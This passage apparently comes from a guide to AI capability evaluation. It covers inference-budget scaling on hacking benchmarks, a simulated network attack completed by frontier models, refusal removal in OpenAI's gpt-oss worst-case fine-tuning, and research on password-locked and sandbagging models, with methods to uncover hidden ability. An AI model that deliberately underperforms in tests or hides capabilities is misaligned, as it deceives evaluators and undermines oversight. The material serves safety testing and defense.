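In March 2026 AISI published an experiment it had run with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Each organisation tested frontier models released up to and including November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

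AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 for easier tasks and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of Larch's 40 exercises would cost about $2,000, which is probably less than the developer pays one tester for three weeks.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Another 25 points at the same rate would require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that people often misread such charts, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis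 looks like steady progress even though the compute needed for each step grows exponentially.

The line must eventually flatten, since no model can succeed more than 100% of the time. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a reinforcement learning course, contrast the typical safety test, which spends less than $100, with a state that could easily spend $10 million running a model. Going from $100 to $10 million takes almost 17 doublings, which at 5.4 points each would add about 90 points. That is not a believable forecast, but a test that stops at $100 can't show where the line flattens.

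AISI cautioned that its result concerns hacking and that METR's results suggest some software tasks behave differently. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. AISI also could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'.

### Reading a success curve

A tester who records when each attempt succeeded can draw a whole curve instead of reporting one score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve as

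S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [κᵢ ≤ t]

N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the final score of attempt i (usually 1 or 0), and κᵢ is the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score. The bracket equals 1 if κᵢ is at most t, and 0 otherwise. On a pass-or-fail test, S(t) is the share of attempts that succeeded within t tokens.

To see whether the score has levelled off, the evaluator compares the curve at the cap with the curve at half the cap:

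g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

This gives the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as weak remaining growth.

Suppose Larch had solved 12 of its 40 exercises by one million tokens and 14 by two million, when the testers stopped. Its score rose from 30% to 35% over the last doubling, so g is 5 / 0.301, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. If each further doubling also added two exercises, Larch would reach the threshold of 24 after five more doublings, at 64 million tokens. The gains would probably shrink, but the developer can't assume they would shrink fast enough to keep Larch below the threshold. If Larch had instead solved all 14 by one million tokens, g would be zero and the same score would be much better evidence of inability.

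The slope is noisy when there are few tasks. One exercise solved late would put Larch at 8 points per tenfold increase, and one fewer would put it at zero. The slope also may not show that the test itself caused a plateau, for instance because a time limit or a cap on turns ended the runs before they used up the token budget.

Using a single long run to estimate performance at many budgets can understate performance at the smaller ones. METR (2026), in a note on measuring ability, points out that an agent that knows it has a week will plan differently from one that knows it has a day. The first two million tokens of a 50-million-token run may therefore look worse than a run whose agent knew from the start that it had only two million. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

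Most published scores can't be checked in this way. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks they used, including model documentation and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not state a token budget. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed that developers evaluate models with curves of performance against compute, and that safety frameworks account for realistic high-compute use.

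### The same test on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the hacking results held in other fields by running six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Every model used the same simple ReAct scaffold with large budgets, compaction and repeated submissions. Each made five attempts at every task with feedback on its answers and five without. The researchers also included existing AISI data from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took all seven tests.

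| Benchmark | Tasks | Highest usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert academic questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | one or two of six |
| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | all six |
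| SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | some |
| HealthBench Hard: health questions | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | none |
| AISI's hacking exercises | 71 | up to 50 million | 50 million | not calculated | all ten |
| The Last Ones: a simulated network attack | 1 | up to 100 million | 100 million | not calculated | three of five |

The two large gains are uncertain. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points is between one and two problems out of 12, and the newer models may have been trained on some of the problems. On both benchmarks, the spread around the average is nearly as large as the average.

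McFadyen and colleagues found small gains on software, but they measured from the top of the usual range. People who test models on SWE-Bench Pro sometimes already allow the equivalent of 16 million tokens. AISI started from 1 million and found that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Extra compute therefore does help with software, but published tests at the top of the range already capture most of the benefit, which a developer who tested at 2 million tokens would have missed.

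The gain on TerminalBench was only 1.3 points, even though all six models were still improving. This apparent contradiction arises partly because the threshold for "still improving" is low. With 86 tasks and five attempts at each, two attempts that succeed in the second half of the budget are enough to cross it.

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The tested model answers a health question without tools, and another model grades the answer against criteria that doctors wrote. Because the tested model can't run code or examine a patient, it has little new information to work with after a few thousand tokens of thought.

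### What it adds to tell a model that it is wrong

In half of the runs, the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer the model submitted. In the other half, it showed the model whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In both cases, the model could keep submitting answers, up to 999 times, unless it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

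Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Between the first submission and the best one, scores rose by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the model eventually succeeded.

Tools probably explain much of the pattern. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, a model can run code to detect errors. On Humanity's Last Exam it has no tools, so a verdict of "incorrect" is the only outside evidence it gets, and this stops it from settling on that answer. On SWE-Bench Pro a model can also run code, but its changes can pass its own checks and still fail the benchmark's tests, so the verdict still gives it new information.

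A safety verdict should depend on whether an attacker would get such feedback. A hacker usually does, because an attempted break-in either opens the system or doesn't. Someone following a model's instructions in a biology laboratory might wait days to learn that a step had failed, and might not learn which one. AISI finds that gains seem strongest in code, hacking and mathematics, and expects that they may be weaker where feedback is missing, slow or noisy. Hacking tests are therefore weak evidence of how much a larger budget would help with biological weapons.

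The scores without feedback are also generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Parallel attempts have the same weakness. When McFadyen and colleagues split one large budget into ten smaller attempts, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but they counted a question as solved if any of the ten answers was right. An attacker who can't recognise the right answer gains less from the extra attempts. METR cites a finding that without an automatic checker, the usual ways of choosing among many answers, such as a majority vote, stop improving after several hundred answers. On FrontierMath, where problems take longer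 to work through, splitting the budget added only about 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

### Why newer models gain more, and where the gains stop

AISI found that until recently, many models stopped improving early as their budgets grew because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes, or planned badly over long stretches. In a simplified example, if a task takes 300 steps and a model has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't undo, it finishes about 5% of the time. If the chance falls to 0.2%, it finishes about 55% of the time, though on short tasks the two error rates would give almost the same results.

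McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark the study analysed this way, with the largest increases on FrontierMath and the hacking exercises. They were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on some benchmarks, but their token use didn't change significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. So the newer models mostly used the budget to solve tasks the older ones couldn't, rather than to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens.

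Newer models get more out of each additional token on some benchmarks, but not on all. The gain per tenfold increase in budget rose clearly with release date on the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but hardly at all on the other three. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared benchmark scores for models released in successive half-years and found no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the budget at which scores peaked generally grew. That comparison mainly used question-answering tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, where McFadyen and colleagues also found no trend. The two results are consistent if newer models have improved most at long tasks that use tools.

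Several other studies found limits to the benefit of longer runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving over the whole range, but continuing a run eventually helped less than starting again. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) had five models work until they had used up a set budget, and their accuracy generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell. A success curve like the one above can never fall, because it counts an attempt as successful from its first success onwards. That curve applies to an attacker who can check the model's work, but an attacker who has to trust its final answer may get worse results from longer runs.

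Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents can do most tasks either more cheaply than a person or not at all. Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI governance, similarly observes that in a METR chart published for GPT-5, the agents' time horizons stalled as spending rose, while people kept completing longer tasks for more pay.

If Cunningham is right, larger budgets should eventually uncover very little. But Cunningham compares budgets with the cost of human labour, and most tests stop far below that cost. A run that costs $10 and does several hours of an expert's work is much cheaper than the expert. A developer could therefore accept Cunningham's argument and still expect the late successes that AISI found, because larger budgets may keep uncovering capabilities well beyond the test's spending limit.

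### From a two-hour to a fourteen-hour time horizon

Budget caps affect time horizon estimates especially strongly because these estimates depend on the longest tasks. AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its hacking exercises at several token budgets, counting an attempt as a success only if the model succeeded within the given budget.

With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the fitted success rate for the best recent models fell to 80% at tasks of roughly two hours. Many attempts at longer exercises had not finished within that budget. With 50 million tokens, successes that came later also count, and the 80% time horizon rises to roughly 14 hours. The budget grew twentyfold and the horizon sevenfold, so each doubling of the budget multiplied the horizon by about 1.6 on average.

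A separate study by Lyptus Research found something similar. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 to 10 million tokens. On average, the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.7 each time the budget doubled.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. Newer models gained more from it than older ones, so the trend line through the successive best models became about 60% steeper for the past year's releases. AISI had earlier estimated, at the lower budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A rate 60% faster would mean doubling about every 2.9 months.

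The 14-hour figure is the least certain one here. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the longest exercise in the collection takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Without the 2.5-million cap, the best models succeed so often that their horizons become impossible to calculate. The 14-hour estimate therefore depends on how the fitted curve continues past the last exercise, and the true figure could be well above or below it. Another of AISI's examples avoids this problem because it lies within the range of the exercises. One recent model's horizon rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Even there, AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the exercises and relied on expert guesses for the rest.

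AISI keeps the low cap for its regular horizon estimates so that it can compare models over time, and it says these estimates understate what the models can do. The two-hour figure is useful for tracking a trend, but a developer who treated it as the upper limit of a model's ability could be wrong by a factor of about seven.

### A simulated attack on a company network

A real attack combines many skills that short exercises test one at a time. Folkerts and colleagues, of AISI and Irregular, tested whether models could combine them using The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. McFadyen and colleagues describe a 32-step task in which the model must explore a company's network, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software to steal protected data from an internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about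 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Models kept making progress as the budget grew, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million tokens.

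No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 10 million would have seen every model fail and wrongly reported that no existing model could do it. McFadyen and colleagues put the cost at about $80 a run, so money would hardly have stopped an attacker from using more tokens.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had changed the model, so this improvement is not part of the elicitation gap. The later version's score levelled off before 100 million tokens, as did the score of the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the later Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. A score that levels off therefore supports the argument that a model is incapable only if the score is also low.

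The range was easier to attack than a real company's network in one important way, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that needs tens of millions of tokens presumably takes many more actions than one that succeeds quickly, and each action gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. Some of the ability that appears only at large budgets may therefore be of little use against a well-monitored target. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

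### What a success costs

An attacker who can try again cares less about the success rate than about the total bill. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) had already developed a similar measure for language models in general. In one of Irregular's examples, a model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost about $224. In another, a model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat tasks like these as practically solved when the likely attackers can afford the cost and can keep trying. The measure matters less when a single failure would alert the target.

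Evaluators can also use cost per success to choose a token budget. If Larch succeeds at an exercise in 1% of attempts that cost $0.50 each, 10% at $2 and 20% at $8, the cost per success is $50, then $20, then $40. It is high at first because almost no attempts succeed on too small a budget, and it rises again when the budget is too large because most of the money goes into runs that have already failed. AISI and Irregular found this dip in their own data, and AISI suggests using it to estimate ability without overspending.

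The dip shows where a thrifty attacker would stop, not the limit of the model's ability. In the example, an attacker with only one chance at a target would pay $8 for a 20% chance of success rather than $2 for a 10% chance. A developer who wants an upper bound on what Larch can do has to test past the dip, until the success curve flattens.

When a model never succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated, but the money spent still sets a lower bound on it. Irregular wants evaluators to report that amount, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one that testers abandoned after $2. If the attempts are independent and many have all failed, the success rate is below about 3 divided by the number of attempts, with 95% confidence. The cost per success is then at least about a third of the money spent. Three hundred failed attempts at $10 each would support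 a claim that a success costs at least $1,000 with that scaffold and budget, while five would support a minimum of only about $20.

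## Further training, and models that hold back in tests

Larch's six testers had no time to fine-tune it, so it solved its 14 exercises with the developer's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning alters a model's weights, which prompts, scaffolds and larger budgets do not do. It is also one of the main remedies for sandbagging, since a model that deliberately fails an exercise can keep failing it however many tokens it gets.

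### Learning from examples and from rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, the tester collects tasks with good solutions, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those solutions a little more likely. Suppose Larch usually responds to a locked file by politely reporting the obstacle and stopping. A few examples in which the solver keeps going could break that habit, even if none of them covers the cipher in the next exercise.

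Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, doesn't require worked solutions. Larch attempts an exercise many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If Larch finds the hidden string in 2 attempts out of 100, training can reinforce whatever it did in those two, and its success rate may rise. If it never finds the string, every attempt gets the same score and Larch learns nothing from the exercise.

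*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes accessible behaviours more likely from training that adds behaviours the model couldn't reach before. According to the paper, this is not the same as the difference between training on examples and training with rewards. Good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, but examples can also just make existing behaviour more common. Reward training that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do.

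### Telling a hidden ability from a new one

Whether training elicits a latent ability or teaches a missing one affects how many people could produce the ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent ability. Teaching a missing one requires more information, so the barrier is higher and easier to predict. Test scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both can improve with training.

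Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much information the training has to supply. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising it finds the correct answer. If it gives that answer probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. They add up the surprises and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

EDL stands for excess description length, ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average surprise on new examples.

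Suppose a model trains on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. While it is guessing, encoding each correct answer takes 2 bits. If the number of bits drops to 0.2 after three questions and stays there, the EDL is 3 × 1.8, or 5.4 bits, so the model needed very little information and probably had the ability already. If the number instead falls evenly to 0.2 over all 1,000 questions, the EDL is about 900 bits. The final loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model had to learn far more from the data.

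The model may use some of the early bits to learn the answer format rather than the subject, and the measured result also depends on the training method.

*Bits That Count*, an empirical study that uses this measure, finds that drawing out an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that, in models with billions of parameters, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones could recover up to half of the performance gap.

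*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes an ability that nobody had hidden on purpose. Fine-tuning on 29 worked examples of reasoning, written by the model DeepSeek R1, recovered substantial reasoning performance in a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. If the examples had taught the whole ability, the small models should have improved too, although they may just be slower to learn. A developer who finds that fine-tuning adds nothing to a small model therefore can't assume the same of a larger one.

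The distinction matters for a verdict about misuse mainly because of the effort an attacker needs. Almost anyone who can fine-tune Larch at all could supply 29 examples, so a developer who skips this step has left out one of the easiest things an attacker might try.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with open weights. Anyone can fine-tune open weights, and the developer can't recall them, so tests of the released version alone are weak evidence of what attackers could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who still couldn't build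 such a model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to remove gpt-oss's refusals, which fell to nearly zero while its general ability held up. They also trained a biology version that could browse the web and a hacking version that practised on 264 capture-the-flag exercises. They mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would therefore presumably be below High as well. For biology, they also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

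The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer, which had given the released model a zero on one test. After training, the model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3. It was generally the most capable open model, though on most tests some existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

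Training improved hacking much less. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained the model heavily on such general skills. Similarly, in METR's GPT-4 experiment, OpenAI's own training had added far more than METR's scaffolds did. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on worked examples and having the model choose among several possible actions, but neither added more than four points.

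According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even robust fine-tuning had not brought the model to High capability in either field.

Wallace and colleagues used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers with a million dollars could match their effort. They still listed ways they might have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, and this omission would tend to make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

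METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counted eight as implemented and considered another, a request for clear criteria for "High", only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. This makes the comparison with o3 harder to judge, because o3 already exceeded the expert baseline on three of the four biology evaluations METR considered. Both o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short of experts on the fourth, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. Much of the biology verdict may therefore depend on a single kind of task, and outsiders can't check how much weight OpenAI gave it.

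### Password-locked models

OpenAI could measure how far training raised gpt-oss's scores, but it had no independent way to know how much ability remained hidden. To test whether a method recovers all of a model's hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models on two sets of answers so that they answered as a strong model would when the prompt contained a password, and imitated a much weaker model when it didn't. For instance, a coding model with 7 billion parameters wrote code like that of a model with one billion when the prompt lacked the password. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on tasks that included programming, mathematics, criticising faulty code and multiple-choice questions, then tried to recover the full scores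 without using the password.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is a single letter and carries little information. Training on one kind of mathematics problem also unlocked the others, and in some cases examples from one area unlocked areas behind different passwords. Fine-tuning worked much less well when the examples came from an area that the researchers had never locked.

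Training worked less well when the examples came from Llama 7B, a less capable model. The locked models outperformed Llama but often did far worse than they could with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakens conclusions from tests like Anthropic's of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on examples from an earlier Claude.

Reward training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code criticism when the locked model's ordinary answers were sometimes right. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a model that rarely solved a problem, so training had few correct answers to reinforce and recovered much less. Reward training would have the same problem with an exercise that Larch never solves.

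### Editing a model's internal activity

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues tried to make the hidden ability harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompts still recovered the ability of both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. The researchers recommended fine-tuning whenever testers have the access it requires.

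They also tried steering, which means changing the numbers that a model computes as it processes text, known as its activations, while leaving the weights alone. On multiple-choice questions it failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that a different kind of edit works. They compare a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it holds back, and take the average difference between them as a direction v. The edit is

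h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

Here h is the activation vector and v has length one. The middle term removes the component of h along v, and the last term replaces it with t\*, the value seen when the model is honest. Earlier steering methods only added a vector of fixed size.

In one small model, the locked state had a value of about −28 along this direction and the unlocked state +68. As Le and colleagues raised the value, accuracy stayed low until about +30, roughly 60% of the way across, and then jumped. Setting the value to zero, as some earlier methods did, would therefore usually not have been enough. The full edit recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on eleven password-locked models, about the same as fine-tuning.

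The method needs an example of the model being honest, which a tester lacks when a model is really sandbagging. For most of these results, Le and colleagues used activations recorded with the password present. A version without the password recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous-knowledge questions. An honest example from a harmless subject does help, since a direction found with school science questions also unlocked answers to hazardous biology questions. But a direction from a model prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing in a model locked by fine-tuning.

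The edit failed against circuit-breaking. When Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter, the edit seemed to recover 89% on the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. But the model's longer text was often incoherent, and by a stricter measure the edit recovered about 35%. A tester who scores only multiple-choice letters could therefore overestimate a recovered ability as well as miss one.

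In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information from one token to another. They found that groups of heads that normally act together become less closely connected when a prompt tells the model to underperform. Switching off the heads that changed most recovered some of the suppressed ability and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Training small adjustments to those heads recovered more.

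They then tried several methods on the locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, and the results do not fit easily with the 2024 findings. The table gives accuracy in percent for two versions of Mistral, one with only its original training ("base") and one also trained to follow instructions ("instruct").

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
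|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Training only the selected heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests of password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning did much worse than putting five examples in a prompt, most likely because of which training examples they used and how many. Their examples came from a general-knowledge test, and they seem to have used few. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions and got poor results when they trained on subjects the lock didn't cover. Fine-tuning also worked in Le and colleagues' experiments, where it recovered at least 90% of the gap on every password-locked model.

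A tester who fine-tunes a model once and sees no improvement shouldn't conclude much from that. No method worked best in every case, and methods that needed fewer resources sometimes beat those that needed more, which is a good reason to try several and keep the highest score.

### One worked example in an auditing game

In those experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers without that knowledge could find such models. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless they received a password, and three were harmless but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the two that were sandbagging.

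Without training the five models, the blue team classified one correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. When it could fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

Fine-tuning was far better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it sometimes raised harmless models' scores too, by 10 percentage points in one case. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Some gains were also poor evidence of ability. Most models reached nearly 100% on noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so they only had to repeat the moves in the example.

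Oak, the sandbagger that escaped detection, held back only on capture-the-flag exercises. The blue team fine-tuned it on other tasks, which didn't change its score on the exercises, and ran out of time to set up training on the exercises themselves. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example from those exercises would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the training brought out more capability than the lock was hiding.

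Like the blue team, Larch's developer has hacking exercises and little time. But the developer's question is easier, because the verdict depends on how well Larch can do, not on why it did worse before. If one worked example took Larch from 14 exercises to 26, the argument that it can't match an apprentice would fail, whether Larch had been sandbagging or had just followed the format poorly. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the tested task itself as a short-term precaution.

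### Why fine-tuning should remove underperformance

Clymer, in the Redwood Research essay, gives a general argument for expecting this to work. The developer has some tasks for training and others for testing. The argument has three premises:

1. If the model holds back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
2. The training signal punishes holding back, so the model gets a worse score whenever it does so.
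3. Where the signal punishes holding back, training removes it.

The first premise can fail when there are few tasks. Clymer imagines a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that training doesn't include it. The chance that training includes none of the tasks it holds back on is 22% if there are two such tasks and 8% if there are three. This happened with Oak, which held back on one kind of task while the blue team trained it on others.

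A model that tries to exploit this faces a trade-off. The more tasks it holds back on, the more likely training is to remove the habit. If it holds back on only a few, it leaves an odd pattern of failing easy tasks of one kind while solving harder ones elsewhere. Clymer warns that this pattern is hard to spot for abilities nobody knows how to predict. Testers have a rough idea of how good a strong programmer should be at hacking, but much less idea of how good a model should be at fooling a monitor.

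When the training examples come from people, the second premise requires them to demonstrate work at least as good as the model's own, which they may not be able to do. Clymer notes that AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, and that a model might do worse by copying people than by using methods that suit it. The loss can be large, as in the Llama experiment, where training on a weaker model's examples left much of the ability hidden.

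Training with rewards doesn't require examples of good work, but it does require a grader that can recognise it. A program can check whether Larch found the hidden string. If the task is to write a research plan or a persuasive argument, a human grader may give a brilliant answer and a competent one the same mark, and then training won't favour the better one. People can compensate for a while by spending a week judging something a model produced in five minutes. Clymer expects this may stop working once models are far better than people at the task.

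The third premise depends on the required change being simple. "Don't hold back" is a short rule, and training on a few examples can remove refusals, which depend on a similarly short rule. If a model reasons that it should fail because it is in a test, training can improve its score by removing that reasoning. But if the model holds back very rarely, holding back barely affects its average training score, and the habit may survive. That would be a serious problem if one success on a dangerous task were enough to cause harm.

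The premises support the verdict on Larch better than they would support one about its ability to deceive its developers, for example, because hacking exercises are plentiful, programs can mark them, and good human solutions exist. But the developer would still have to fine-tune Larch on the kind of exercise used in the test.

### Artificial locks and real sandbagging

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers had trained to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues gave several reasons why abilities that become hidden without such training may be harder to recover. A password lock can work as a simple switch, while natural underperformance might have a much more complicated mechanism. Their locked models had also just been trained to do the task well with the password, which perhaps made the ability unusually easy to recover. And because the weak answers imitated a model's real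 attempts at the task, reward training had some successes to reinforce.

They tested one of these worries by building small models that were locked from the start of training. Unlocking them took two to four times as many examples, still a small number. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of goals they have developed. They add that a real sandbagger might be easier to catch if it reasons about its plan in writing, which their trained models did not need to do.

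Le and colleagues studied a case somewhat closer to natural sandbagging. Using only rewards, they trained small models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt's wording suggested an evaluation. One model scored about 85% normally and 4% on prompts with such wording, even when the wording was new to it. Their edit recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families. In a variant where the model wrote free text, the edit failed in three of four attempts unless it also damaged the writing. They left open whether the edit would work on sandbagging that nobody had trained into a model.

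Every experiment of this kind is also limited to testing whether a method recovers an ability that researchers can already bring out in some other way, such as with a password. Researchers could not build a test case for an ability that no known method could bring out.

The password-locked models are probably a hard test for closing the ordinary elicitation gap, where a model underperforms because of its habits or a misunderstood format. Researchers trained those models specifically to fail, and a few good examples usually undid that training. The 29 reasoning examples suggest that just as little training can bring out abilities that nobody had locked. These results are much weaker evidence about a capable model that means to deceive its testers, because none of the password-locked models was trying to keep its ability hidden during training.

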